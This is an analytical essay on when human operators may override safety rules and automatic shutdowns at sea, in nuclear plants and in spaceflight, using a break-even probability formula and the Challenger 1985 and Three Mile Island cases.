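The argument for a narrow reading is that other people rely on the rule. Two ships that meet at night may have no common language and no time to negotiate. A fixed rule about which ship must keep clear lets each officer predict what the other will do. If officers may instead do whatever seems seamanlike, one may turn left just as the other turns right, and two sensible decisions can cause a collision. Briggs and Hamblen use this argument against leaving matters to good seamanship. They add that the regulations have to work for amateurs in small boats as well as professional crews, which favors a simple rule even if an expert could sometimes improve on it.

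Nobody can write rules for every case. Austin thinks Rule 2(b) does not suit ships that manoeuvre together under an agreed plan. He argues that its framers had in mind strangers proceeding independently, and that the number of large tankers under escort in confined waters is growing. He suggests adding a paragraph to Rule 2 for vessels that act as a unit. After the appeal, the trial court raised the tanker's share of the blame only from 25% to 30%, which gives some support to his view that the practical position remained unclear.

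Austin's proposal is better than stretching Rule 2(b), because crews could read the new paragraph before they sailed. But the Puget Sound collision is a weak example of the need for it. The plan worked while all three vessels followed it. When one drifted out of position, the people on the tanker needed a rule that required them to act, and the ordinary overtaking rule did. A plan for several ships to move together is most likely to need a backup when one crew has lost track of what it is doing.

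The reliance argument is also weaker outside the crossing rules. No approaching ship sets its course by whether the engineer off the headland has disabled her low-pressure trip. There are good reasons to restrict what she may do, since she may be mistaken and may destroy the engine, but her decision would not confuse other crews. Much the same is true of a nuclear plant's licence, which binds one company and does not guide the operators of other plants. In aviation, the argument applies to some rules more than others. A pilot who lands below the visibility minimum mainly endangers those on board, while one who leaves an assigned altitude may enter airspace that a controller has given to another aircraft.

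### Why the nuclear regulator adopted its rule

Before the NRC adopted section 50.54(x) in 1983, its regulations did not allow a plant to depart from its licence under any conditions. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memorandum from the Commission's secretary, records the vote to propose a change and attaches the proposal. According to the proposal, experience had shown that companies were understandably reluctant to break their licences, and that this reluctance could hinder efforts to protect the public in an emergency.

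The main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressurised-water reactors have tanks called accumulators, which hold water and pressurised nitrogen gas. The nitrogen pushes the water into the reactor if the pressure there falls far enough. During the accident, these tanks had to be shut off from the reactor so that nitrogen would not follow the water into the core. The technical specifications prohibited this because the reactor's cooling system was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen the need when the plant was licensed.

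The proposal that Chilk circulated also describes less dramatic possibilities. Several pieces of equipment may fail together, so that the emergency procedures conflict or no longer fit the situation. An accident that the designers analysed may unfold differently from how they expected. And the technical specifications require routine tests at fixed intervals, so a test can fall due during an emergency. Carrying it out might distract the crew from the accident or disable equipment they need. This last case shows that a sensible requirement can become harmful because of when it applies, even without any exotic failure.

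The Commission expected the rule to be used rarely. A plant with time to request a licence change was to do so, and a plant whose existing procedures fitted the situation was to follow them. The proposal also rejected a recommendation that NRC staff should agree to each departure, partly because the rule was meant for situations that left no time to get their agreement.

The commissioners approved the proposal but had some reservations. Commissioners Ahearne and Asselstine observed that it gave plants little guidance for recognising when they could depart from a licence, and gave NRC staff no standards for deciding when to take enforcement action. Chairman Palladino agreed, and the Commission published these views as its own and asked for comments on both points. Commissioner Roberts wanted the staff to weigh the circumstances carefully before penalising anyone. Commissioner Gilinsky thought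 the decision to depart from a licence should belong to a senior operator, because ordinary reactor operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications.

Ahearne and Asselstine identified a real weakness that remains in the permission. Section 50.54(x) does not define "emergency" or "reasonable action". A definition would have been hard to write, since the rule is meant to cover situations its writers could not imagine, but without one an operator has to guess how the regulator will later judge the decision.

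Plants must report departures under section 50.54(x), which are a separate category in the NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines*. An event from before the rule best shows how failed instruments might lead to such a departure. The NRC's *Information Notice No.80-10* describes a reactor that was running at about full power when a short circuit pulled down a 24-volt supply to its instruments. The power supplies tripped within half a second, and much of the indication in the control room disappeared. The plant's condition was changing so fast that the operators doubted the remaining readings. Because the event happened in 1980 or earlier, they could not have invoked section 50.54(x). If the licence had required an action that depended on one of the missing readings, they would have had no lawful alternative.

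The NRC has since carried the permission into Part 53, its newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants. Section 53.740(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations still requires an emergency, an immediate need to act and no apparent alternative. It changes the list of people who can approve a departure, to fit plants with new kinds of staff. The permission applies even to "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designs are meant to deal with accidents without relying on an operator to step in. Such a plant may still need a person who can recognise that the licence forbids the right action, even if it doesn't need one to carry out its planned response.

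### Overriding an engine shutdown

The SOLAS permission is unusual because the authorities do most of their work before the ship sails, when they decide which shutdowns an engine will have, which of them the crew can override, and what the switch will look like. The Iranian Classification Society's rules for drilling units set typical conditions. The safety system may stop the propulsion automatically only in cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. As under the Coast Guard's rules, any override must have a guard against accidental use and a visible indicator that shows when it is active.

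The switch must be guarded so that an engineer who leans on it doesn't remove a protection by accident. The override must also show when it is active, because otherwise it can remain on after the emergency ends. The engineer on the next watch would then reasonably assume that the engine will stop if the oil fails, and would not know to monitor the pressure.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adds a requirement in its *Unified Interpretation of SOLAS Regulation II-1/27.5* (2010) that someone establish and document the consequences of overriding each automatic shut-off. For the low oil pressure trip, a good document might give the engineer an estimate of how long the bearings would last without oil at low power. Her decision off the headland could depend on whether that is thirty seconds or ten minutes. The interpretation does not specify how detailed the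 document must be, and a sentence warning of "possible engine damage" would be of little use to her.

The same interpretation covers the oil mist detectors that caused several of the accidents described earlier. It applies to diesel engines of at least 2,250 kilowatts or with cylinders more than 300 mm across. On low-speed engines of that size, the detector, or an equivalent device such as a bearing temperature monitor, should raise an alarm and start a slow-down, so a false alarm leaves the ship with some propulsion while the crew investigate. On medium-speed and high-speed engines, the device is part of the automatic shut-off, and a false alarm stops the ship's propulsion unless the crew have an override and reach it in time.

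The Coast Guard bans overriding the low oil pressure trip, and the classification societies ban overrides that would wreck the engine, for the same reason. The crew use such an override to gain time at the risk of the engine. If the oil really has gone, a large engine may seize so soon that the crew lose it and gain almost no time, and the failure may injure people in the engine room. Overspeed is another natural candidate for a ban on overrides, because an engine that is running away can break apart in seconds, too fast for anyone's judgement to help.

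This reasoning is convincing only if the oil pressure is actually low. If only the sensor has failed, the forbidden override would do no harm and might save the ship. A regulator that forbids the override accepts losing some ships this way to prevent engineers from destroying working engines, or killing themselves, on a wrong guess. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the sensors fail and how often ships are somewhere dangerous when they do.

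SOLAS gives oil failure as its example of a failure that needs a shut-off, but the same regulation lets each flag state decide whether to allow overrides. Two ships off the same headland with the same failed sensor can therefore be in different legal positions. One may have a guarded override switch with a warning light, which the engineer has to decide whether to use. If the other has no switch, its engineer can only replace the sensor, find another source of power or drop the anchor.

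### Whether a missing measurement is an emergency

None of these permissions covers the failure of the instrument itself. When it fails, the operator can't tell whether the machine is in danger, and the rule depends on a reading she doesn't have. She would still be mostly wrong to argue that the failure is itself an emergency that frees her to use her judgement, for reasons that differ slightly between the texts.

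At sea, broken electronics do not justify departing from the collision rules under Rule 2(b). Briggs and Hamblen insisted that the rules must be usable by vessels that have no radar or other electronic aids, or whose aids are switched off or out of order. In the case before them, Alexandra 1's automatic identification system, which broadcasts a ship's position and course, was not working, and Ever Smart's radar plotting aid was following the pilot's launch instead of the tanker. Yet both crews could have taken bearings of each other by compass or radar throughout. An officer who loses one instrument cannot plead special circumstances if another instrument on board measures the same thing.

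A harder case arises when nobody can take the measurement by any method. In wartime, the ammunition ship Alcoa Rambler was leaving Halifax, Nova Scotia, past a crowded anchorage when she collided with the Norefjord, which was weaving between the anchored vessels. Those vessels hid the Norefjord's hull until about a minute and a half before the collision, so the Rambler's crew could not take a series of bearings. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that the crossing rules did not apply, because the crew could not have known that the other ship was crossing. Briggs and Hamblen accept that result for crowded waters where bearings are impossible.

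So when a measurement is missing at sea, the rule may not apply at all, and the crew then need no excuse for departing from it. The Rambler's crew still had to act as prudent seamen, and they did so by stopping the engines when they saw the Norefjord's masts and going full astern when they saw her hull. Collision Rule 7 also covers how officers should treat doubt about a collision, but it matters more to how they should decide than to whether they may depart from the rules.

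The SOLAS regulation for engines sets no emergency test for a missing measurement. If the ship has an override, its use does not depend on proof that the sensor has failed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety control systems* addresses one kind of lost signal in advance. It requires that a trip on an automated US ship not operate merely because the normal electrical supply has failed, unless stopping is the fail-safe state. A power cut to the safety system is therefore not treated as the danger the system guards against. The same principle should apply to the engineer's sensor, but the rule is for designers and gives her no authority over a trip that has already happened.

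The nuclear texts treat the loss of instruments as serious, but not as permission to break the licence. *NUREG-1022, Rev. 3 Supplement 1* (Lewin, 2014), an NRC guidance document, covers the duty to report a major loss of the ability to assess an emergency. In a 2013 report to the NRC, one plant described a fault that might have cut power to control-room instruments used in its emergency procedures. The plant called the loss of those instruments a significant loss of emergency response capability, though all of them were still working. Such a report means that the plant is less able to cope with an accident, not that there is one or that breaking the licence would protect anyone.

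A plant's technical specifications also contain required actions for failed systems. When an instrument fails, operators will often have a compliant action available, and in that case section 50.54(x) does not let them depart from the licence. The section could apply in something like the 1980 event, when much of the control room was blank and the remaining readings were in doubt. The operators would still need a reason to believe that the public was in danger and that following the licence would make it worse. Losing instruments might make it easier to meet the other condition, since the crew may see fewer actions that comply with the licence, but it does not by itself show that the public is in danger.

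Aviation comes closest to an exception, because a pilot cannot stop in flight to repair an instrument. If an aircraft loses all its airspeed indications in cloud, the pilot has to keep controlling its speed and eventually land without them. That could well be an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, even if everything else on the aircraft is working. If the same instruments fail at the gate, section 91.3(b) does not apply, because the aircraft is not in flight. If a single fuel gauge fails in clear weather, soon after the pilot has checked that the tanks are full, the pilot has a reason to land early, but the failure does not require immediate action and so does not justify breaking a rule.

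Whether there is an emergency depends on what will happen while the reading is missing. In a flat calm two hundred miles from land, the engineer could leave the engine stopped while she replaced the sensor, so the same fault and the same ignorance about the oil would not be an emergency. Off the headland, the gale and the rocks create the emergency, and would do so even if every gauge on board were working. The engineer therefore knows that stopping is dangerous, but not that running the engine is any better, because the bearings may really be dry. To compare the two, she has to judge how likely a real oil failure is without the one instrument that measures it.

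## Deciding without the reading

The engineer off the headland has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be against how likely it is. For this, she only needs to know whether the chance of a real oil failure is above or below a threshold, which she can calculate from the losses each mistake would cause.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the oil is gone. Let S be the extra loss from leaving the engine stopped if the oil is fine, and R the extra loss from running it if the oil is gone. "Extra" means compared with the better choice in the same circumstances, so the better choice has an extra loss of zero.

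| | The oil is fine | The oil has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the engine stopped | S | 0 |
| Run the engine | 0 | R |

Leaving the engine stopped is a mistake only if the oil is fine, so its expected extra loss is (1 − p) × S. Running the engine is a mistake only if the oil has gone, so its expected extra loss is p × R. Running is better when p × R is smaller than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

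p < S / (S + R)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, p*. The override does less expected harm than leaving the trip in force only when the probability is below p*.

The threshold p* depends heavily on where the ship is, as an example with invented costs in millions of dollars shows. Near the rocks, a stopped ship will probably ground, so let S be 30, and let R, the cost of a ruined engine, be 2. Then p* is 30/32, or about 0.94, and the engineer should run the engine unless she is at least 94% sure that the oil has gone. In open sea, stopping the engine only delays the ship, so let S be 0.1 and keep R at 2. Then p* is 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and she should leave the engine stopped unless she is at least 95% sure that the oil is fine.

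R is small near the rocks because this example assumes that the ship will go ashore anyway if the oil has gone. That may be too pessimistic, since Viking Sky's crew refilled their tanks and restarted the engines in time to avoid grounding. If the engineer had an even chance of doing the same, running the engine dry would remove that chance and add 15 to the expected loss. R would then be 17 and p* would fall to 0.64. She would still run the engine on an even chance of danger, but by a much smaller margin.

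Suppose she finds substitute evidence, meaning another observation that bears on the same danger. An electric motor drives the oil pump, and it draws less current if the pump has lost its oil and is turning in air. The ammeter shows a steady current. Imagine 200 ships that have lost the pressure signal in this way, with oil still reaching the bearings on 100 of them. The ammeter is steady on 90 of those ships and on 10 of the ships without oil at the bearings, perhaps because a blocked pipe keeps the pump working hard while the bearings run dry. A steady ammeter is therefore nine times as likely if oil is reaching the bearings as if it isn't. Of the 100 ships with a steady ammeter, 10 have no oil at the bearings, so this evidence lowers the probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.1.

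Near the rocks, the probability of 0.1 is far below the threshold of 0.94, so she should override. In open sea, it is above the threshold of 0.05, so she shouldn't. Running the engine there has an expected extra loss of 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, compared with 0.9 × $100,000, or $90,000, for leaving it stopped.

The ammeter did not change either decision, because at an even chance she should already have been running the engine near the rocks and leaving it stopped in open sea. Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could move p across the break-even point, and near the rocks each minute spent looking for it brings the ship closer to grounding. In open sea, where she has time, a second indicator as good as the first would bring p down to about 0.012 and justify running the engine. This holds only if the two indicators can fail independently, so a lamp on the ammeter's own circuit would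 add almost nothing.

### When running the engine could kill someone

If running the engine without oil could kill the people in the engine room, R might be 300 instead of 2. Near the rocks, p* then falls to 30/330, or 0.09, and the override is no longer justified at a probability of 0.1. The expected loss is 30 from running and 27 from stopping, so one more piece of fairly weak evidence could reverse the decision, and another check is worth making if the ship has a minute to spare. Regulators who forbid overriding a particular shutdown are in effect treating R as so large that an engineer could almost never be sure enough to override it.

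Setting S at 30 assumes that everyone survives if the ship grounds, which is optimistic in a gale. If the grounding could kill as many people as the engine could, S should also be near 300, p* returns to about a half, and the override is justified again. The person deciding can easily overlook the passengers' lives, because the engine crew are physically present and the passengers' deaths are hypothetical. People who object to putting lives and money on one scale can still compare how many people each mistake would endanger and how badly, which gives them the ratio of S to R without putting a price on lives.

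Reducing the possible harm may be easier than improving the estimate of p. If the engineer can clear the engine room and run the engine from a remote control position, R falls back towards 2 and she can decide without knowing whether p is 0.08 or 0.12.

### When the probability is only a range

The even chance was a guess. A real engineer would more likely think the sensor was probably at fault, without being sure, and might put the chance of a real oil failure somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Near the rocks, that estimate is precise enough to decide on, because the whole range is below 0.94.

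The decision is harder when the range includes the break-even point. Suppose that in open sea she puts the chance between 0.02 and 0.3, and p* is 0.05. She has time there, so she should look for more evidence. If she has to choose now, she can compare the most that each choice could cost her. If the true probability is p, the wrong choice has an expected extra cost of (S + R) times the distance between p and p*. Running the engine could cost an expected $530,000 more than stopping, if p is 0.3. Stopping could cost at most an expected $58,000 more than running, if p is 0.02, so she should leave the engine stopped. Comparing worst cases this way always gives the same result as comparing the midpoint of the range with p*.

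A more cautious person might always use the top of the range and override only if even that is below p*. This is sensible where stopping does little harm, because someone who badly wants the engine back will tend to estimate too low. Near the rocks, it can be a serious mistake. With a range of 0.3 to 0.97, it would leave the engine stopped, avoiding an expected loss of at most about $1 million but risking one of about $20 million.

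### Collision Rule 7

Under Rule 7 of the collision regulations for ships, as printed in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2022), an officer must use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision, and "if there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist". The rule also forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". A clearly changing compass bearing to another ship normally suggests that there is no risk, but a risk may still exist if that ship is very large or close. Rule 8(e) provides for slowing down or stopping if the officer needs more time to assess the situation.

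For most encounters between ships, the break-even formula gives the same answer. If slowing down costs $1,000 in time and fuel and a collision costs $10 million, p* is about one in ten thousand, and any real doubt implies a higher probability than that. An officer who treats every doubt as a danger will therefore nearly always be right to do so, and doesn't have to estimate anything during a night watch. The engineer in open sea could apply the same principle by treating the oil as gone, and would lose very little.

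The two approaches give different answers near the rocks. If she deems the oil failure to exist because she can't exclude it, she leaves the engine stopped and the ship goes ashore. She could just as well deem the grounding to exist, since she can't exclude that either, and then she should run the engine. Treating doubt as danger settles a decision only when the doubt concerns a single danger and the precaution does little harm. Stopping the ship, the remedy in Rule 8(e), gains time to think in clear water but fails off a lee shore for the same reason, because the ship drifts towards the rocks while she thinks.

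The two approaches also differ on how much evidence is enough. When the ammeter is steady, the chance of an oil failure is one in ten, which still leaves doubt by any ordinary standard. Under Rule 7, the operator must therefore treat the danger as real, however burdensome the precaution. Under the formula, a one-in-ten chance may or may not justify stopping, depending in part on that burden.

Near the rocks, the engineer can use the formula without breaking the ban on assumptions from scanty information, even though the formula needs a probability from somebody who may know almost nothing. The ban rightly applies to an engineer who concludes that the oil is fine because the sensor has broken, but she doesn't need to believe that to run the engine. She can honestly say that she has no idea whether there is oil, and run the engine because she is less than 94% sure that there isn't.

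Rule 7 is less vulnerable than the formula to wishful estimates. A tired or frightened person using the formula can convince themselves that a probability is 0.04 rather than 0.1, and so justify whatever they already wanted to do. The blunt rule is better where stopping does little harm. The formula is worth its risks only where stopping is itself dangerous, and its user should then keep to coarse estimates and ask whether an unfriendly colleague would accept them.

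### Challenger, 29 July 1985

On 29 July 1985, a computer shut down one of the space shuttle Challenger's three main engines on the way to orbit, although the engine was not overheating. Each engine had two sensors measuring the temperature at its high-pressure fuel pump. The sensors were very thin platinum wires, whose electrical resistance rises as they get hotter. To stop an overheating engine before it exploded, the engine's computer shut it down if the temperature was over the limit in three successive readings, taken one second apart. The computer ignored readings too high to be credible.

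The sequence below combines two 1985 NASA accounts, *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* and the *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*.

| Time after lift-off (min:s) | What happened | Automatic shutdown of the other engines |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | One sensor on engine 1 began to drift | On |
| 3:41 | The other sensor on engine 1 failed, and the computer disregarded it | On |
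| 5:43 | The drifting sensor passed the limit and engine 1 shut down | Switched off automatically |
| About 7:00 | The shuttle could now reach Europe on one engine | Switched on again from Houston |
| 8:00 to 8:10 | It passed the last point at which it could lose another engine and still dispose safely of its fuel tank | On |
| 8:13 | A sensor on engine 3 passed the limit | Switched off on a call from Houston |
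| 9:42 | The engines cut off, with the shuttle 110 feet per second short of its target speed | |

The false reading on engine 1 was high enough to trigger a shutdown but not high enough for the computer to reject it. The engine's other sensor was already out, so one bad wire was enough to shut the engine down.

The first override was automatic. Once engine 1 had stopped, the shuttle's system disabled the temperature limits on the other two engines so that more bad sensors could not stop them too. NASA had evidently decided before the flight that, with one engine gone, a second false shutdown was a greater risk than running without the limits. Meanwhile Brian Perry, the flight dynamics officer in Houston, worked out that the shuttle could still reach a lower orbit on two engines if it burned off some fuel to reduce its weight. The burn began 25 seconds after the shutdown.

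At about seven minutes the shuttle was going fast enough to reach a European airfield on a single engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, wanted the limits back on, and the crew restored them. Perry explained afterwards that from this point the shuttle could avoid coming down in the water even if a second engine failed. Howard had no new reason to trust the sensors, but S had dropped while R, the harm from an exploding engine, had not changed. The break-even probability therefore fell, and an override that had been reasonable a minute earlier no longer was. Howard said one of her team's most important jobs was "to figure out where that switch should be".

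About a minute later, S rose again. The shuttle had flown past the point where it could land on one engine and be sure of dropping its fuel tank somewhere safe. About five seconds later, a sensor on engine 3 failed, and the remaining sensor on that engine read close to the limit. Howard called for the limits to be turned off. Cleon Lacefield, the flight director, repeated the call to Dick Richards, who radioed the crew.

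Howard had limited information at that moment. She had lost three of her six sensors and one of her three engines. The last sensor on engine 3 seemed to be behaving like the ones that had just shut down engine 1. She needed both remaining engines to reach orbit. By her own account, the engines' other measurements looked good.

Firmer evidence came later, when engineers reviewed the data from engine 1 and found that an oxidizer valve had not moved and that the discharge pressures were normal. If the pump had really been running hot, it would have drawn more power, and the engine would have opened the valve further to supply it. Flight controllers could see both measurements during the launch, but NASA does not record whether Howard checked them before she called. Eleven days after the launch, the agency still described its conclusion that the sensors were at fault as tentative, and said it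 would not launch again until it fully understood the shutdown. The mission report in September added that the second sensor on engine 3 had stayed within its limit and that the engine had performed satisfactorily.

Howard was also right to suspect several sensors at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*, three of these sensors had failed on earlier launches, though never two on one flight. Rocketdyne, which built the engines, found that the temperature it used to join parts of the sensor body had left the platinum wire brittle. Sensors made this way shared the weakness, so a second hot reading on the same engine did little to confirm the first.

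The loss from a second shutdown is less clear than later retellings suggest. Perry said the problem was where the tank would go, while Tom Holloway, who ran the flight directors' office, thought the call could have saved the shuttle. Holloway added that it was very hard to know whether the sensor would have stopped the engine. The loss on the other side, R, was a possible explosion with seven people aboard. With R that large, the override made sense mainly because real overheating was so unlikely, given what the rest of the engine was doing.

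NASA called relying on a trained person to watch the data and react as fast as the computer a gamble, though perhaps not against great odds. That seems optimistic. A shutdown call would have had to pass from Howard to Lacefield to Richards to the crew, and companies fit automatic trips to machines like this because a few seconds matter. Human monitoring was better than nothing, but it did not replace the protection Howard had removed.

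### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, operators also overrode a safety system based on substitute evidence, and the reactor partly melted. The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to release excess pressure, as intended, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

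The operators most needed to know whether water covered the reactor core, but no instrument measured that. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that in normal operation the vessel holding the core was always full, so nobody had seen a need for a level gauge. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a separate tank with steam in the top that controls the pressure in the cooling system. As long as the pressurizer held plenty of water, they assumed the core was covered.

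This inference is good when the plant is running normally, but it fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, where the stuck valve was. Water moves up through the tank towards the opening. As the pressure falls, water in the reactor starts to boil, and the steam pushes more water out of the vessel and into the pressurizer. The level in the tank therefore rises while the water covering the core is being lost.

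About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and feared that the system would "go solid", meaning that water would fill it completely and leave no cushion of steam to control the pressure. They had been trained to prevent this. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

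This was a releasing override, although the safety system was running a machine instead of stopping one. S was the extra harm from letting the pumps run if there was no leak, and R was the extra harm from cutting them back if there was one. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. Suppose that a solid system would have caused $10 million in damage, which is a generous estimate. Then p* is about 0.01, so the operators should have cut the flow only if they were at least 99% sure that the plant was not leaking.

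The operators had reasons to be much less sure. The pressure was falling while the level rose. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, and one of the plant's procedures treated a temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The operators remembered readings of about 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm indicated water in the bottom of the reactor building, and soon afterwards the temperature and pressure in the building rose.

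A small leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time, and the relief valve had just opened, so the operators expected the pipe to take a while to cool. This explanation for the heat was reasonable at first, but it became less convincing as the pipe stayed hot and water kept collecting below. The relief valve's indicator light also misled them, because it went dark when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed.

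The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island was reluctant to blame the operators alone. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, the operators could not silence the trivial ones, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The suppliers and the regulator also knew more than the operators did. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too, the pressurizer level had risen while the pressure fell, and the operators had interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but nobody passed clear instructions to other plants.

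The pressurizer gauge was probably working during the accident. EG&G Idaho, an engineering contractor, studied whether its readings were valid. In experiments that reproduced the accident on test equipment, the water level behaved very much as the gauge had shown. The operators had an accurate measurement of the pressurizer, but they could no longer infer anything reliable about the core from it.

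### When substitute evidence is good enough

Comparing the two cases suggests three tests for substitute evidence.

| Test | Challenger | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Could the fault that spoiled the first reading also spoil this one? | No: the valve position and pressures did not depend on the platinum wires | Yes: the stuck valve itself pushed the pressurizer level up, and the light showed only the command to the valve |
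| Is there a known link to the danger, and does it hold during the failure in question? | Yes: a pump running hot would have moved the oxidizer valve | No: the level tracked the water over the core only while the vessel was full |
| Did anyone look for signs that pointed the other way? | Partly: Howard judged that the other engine measurements looked good | Hardly: the crew explained away the hot pipe and did not act on the falling pressure |

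The second test is the easiest to fail without noticing. The operators' inference had always held during normal operation, so their experience supported it. To find the flaw, they would have had to ask what the pressurizer would show during a leak. A leak at the top of the tank would produce a high level, so a high level was no evidence against such a leak.

The engineer can assess each instrument on her panel the same way. The bearing thermometers are separate from the failed pressure sensor, but they can't show whether the bearings had oil because the engine stopped within seconds of losing the signal, too soon for dry bearings to get hot. The pump's ammeter is more useful because the electric pump is still running, and its current would change at once if it lost its oil. She should check that the ammeter doesn't share a cable or power supply with the pressure sensor.

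She should also decide before she restarts what would change her mind, because afterwards she will be inclined to explain warning signs away. A falling current, oil in the bilge below the engine or a knocking bearing would each be evidence against a broken sensor. The crew at Three Mile Island considered such signs one at a time and found a harmless reason for each, but the signs together should have worried them far more. If three independent signs are each three times as likely with a leak as without one, all three together are 27 times as likely, which raises a 5% probability of a leak to nearly 60%.

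The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued similar instructions within three weeks of the accident. Its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) directed plants to train operators not to override automatic safety equipment unless leaving it running would make the plant unsafe, and not to act on one indication alone when others could confirm it. The second instruction applies only where confirmation is available, so it does not prevent an operator with one remaining indication from acting on it.

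The bulletin also corrected a safety system designed around the same mistaken inference. At some plants with Westinghouse reactors, the emergency pumps started automatically only if the pressure and the pressurizer level were both low. In an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, the level would have stayed high and the pumps might not have started. The NRC told those plants to let low pressure alone start the pumps, and told operators to start them by hand on the same signal.

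## Who decides, and how an override is limited and ended

On the ship off the headland, the master can see the rocks from the bridge and judge the drift, and so knows S, the loss from staying stopped in the break-even formula. The engineer can't see the rocks from the engine room, but she knows the engine and can read the ammeter on the oil pump, which the master can't see, so she knows more about R and p. Each needs the other's information, and one of them has to give the order.

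At sea, the master makes the final decision. IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, a set of management rules that became mandatory in 1998, requires every shipping company to establish that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions about safety and pollution. This means the master's judgement prevails over the company's, but the master still cannot override an engine's safety system if the engine has no override switch.

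The guidelines that preceded the Code, IMO (1989), base this authority on responsibility. Because the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship, the company must appoint someone competent and give that person the support and authority to do the job. It would be unfair and dangerous to blame the master for a grounding after a distant office had decided to leave the engine stopped. The responsibility is also personal, and IIMS's *Responsibilities and authority of a ship's master regarding the ISM Code*, from a marine surveyors' institute, warns that a captain's liability can sometimes extend to loss of freedom.

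One ferry company's *Job Description Master* (2025) makes the master the "ultimate authority on board", with the power to make any decision the master considers necessary for safety of life. It adds that the master must protect the owners' interests, because the master's decisions usually bind them. These duties may conflict off a lee shore, where the order that keeps people off the rocks may also ruin the owners' engine.

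The master doesn't have to make every decision. The ISM Code also requires the company to document the authority of everyone whose work affects safety. A company could therefore authorize the engineer on watch in advance to use the low-pressure override at once if the bridge has told her the ship is in danger.

### The senior operator at a nuclear plant

When a US nuclear plant departs from its licence in an emergency, section 50.54(y) requires approval "as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator". In 2004 the regulator's staff approved an industry template under which even the emergency director, the highest-ranking person in the plant's response, needed a senior operator's approval. Some people in the industry asked whether this contradicted the regulator's earlier position.

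NRC's draft *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that "as a minimum" sets the lowest rank that may approve a departure. Any senior operator for the unit may approve one alone, but if more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them. They do not need a senior operator's licence or a senior operator's agreement, though a plant may choose to require both people to agree. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008) lists the final clarification under 29 October 2008.

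This keeps a single chain of command, which is valuable in an emergency, but it is hard to reconcile with Commissioner Gilinsky's wish that the decision be made by someone trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. Senior operators must also work on watch regularly, under requirements that NRC's *Clarified Guidance for Licensed Operator Watch-Standing Proficiency* (2007) explains. An unlicensed manager may have neither the training nor the recent practice. A sensible manager would ask the senior operator before deciding, even though the rule doesn't require it. The clarification doesn't define "available", so a plant should decide beforehand whether a manager who can only be reached by telephone counts.

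Section 50.72 of the federal rules then requires the plant to report the departure to the NRC as soon as practical, and always within an hour. Under the ISM Code, a ship reports accidents, hazardous situations and breaches of requirements to its own company, which must investigate them.

### How well people take over

A master who is asleep or at dinner has to reach the bridge and understand the situation before deciding anything. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) used an online questionnaire to ask 47 masters how long they thought this took them. Of these, 38 had answered emergency calls to the bridge, about 11 each on average.

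The masters estimated that they need an average of 2.9 minutes to take over in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times. For the most stressful call they could remember, the masters estimated that they needed 3.1 minutes to take over and had 8.1 minutes available. That left an average of five minutes to decide and act, but a master who needed ten minutes to take over would have been too late.

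In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the handover from the officer on watch effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms effective. An engineer who telephones the bridge should therefore say what has failed and what she wants to do, since the master may learn little from the alarm panel.

These figures are rough because they come from memory, and people may remember themselves as quicker than they were. They also include the walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues cite other research that puts a safe takeover at around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room.

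An operator who arrives in time may still make a bad decision. In a Norwegian ship simulator, seven second-year deck officers each supervised an autonomous 80-metre container ship through the same eight encounters, for a total of 56 runs. The encounters were based on real traffic from a set of 1,010 ferry crossings of a fjord. In each run, the system called the officer to the bridge and displayed a planned manoeuvre on a chart. The officer had one to two minutes to assess the plan before the ship began to turn, and could accept it or take control. Experts had judged beforehand that half of the plans needed intervention.

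One officer took control in seven of the eight encounters, which stopped all four bad plans but also replaced three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice, so at least two bad plans went ahead. In one encounter all seven officers correctly intervened. In another, five of the seven intervened unnecessarily, and two of those interventions brought the ship too close to another vessel. The officers responsible realised this only in the interviews afterwards, if at all. Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, so an operator's confidence is a poor reason to trust an override.

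Seven officers are too few to show how often navigators in general make these mistakes. The encounters were deliberately difficult, and the officers had never worked with the system. Some intervened only to start the manoeuvre sooner, which is often good seamanship. But all their instruments were working, and an officer with a missing reading would have had the same two minutes and less information.

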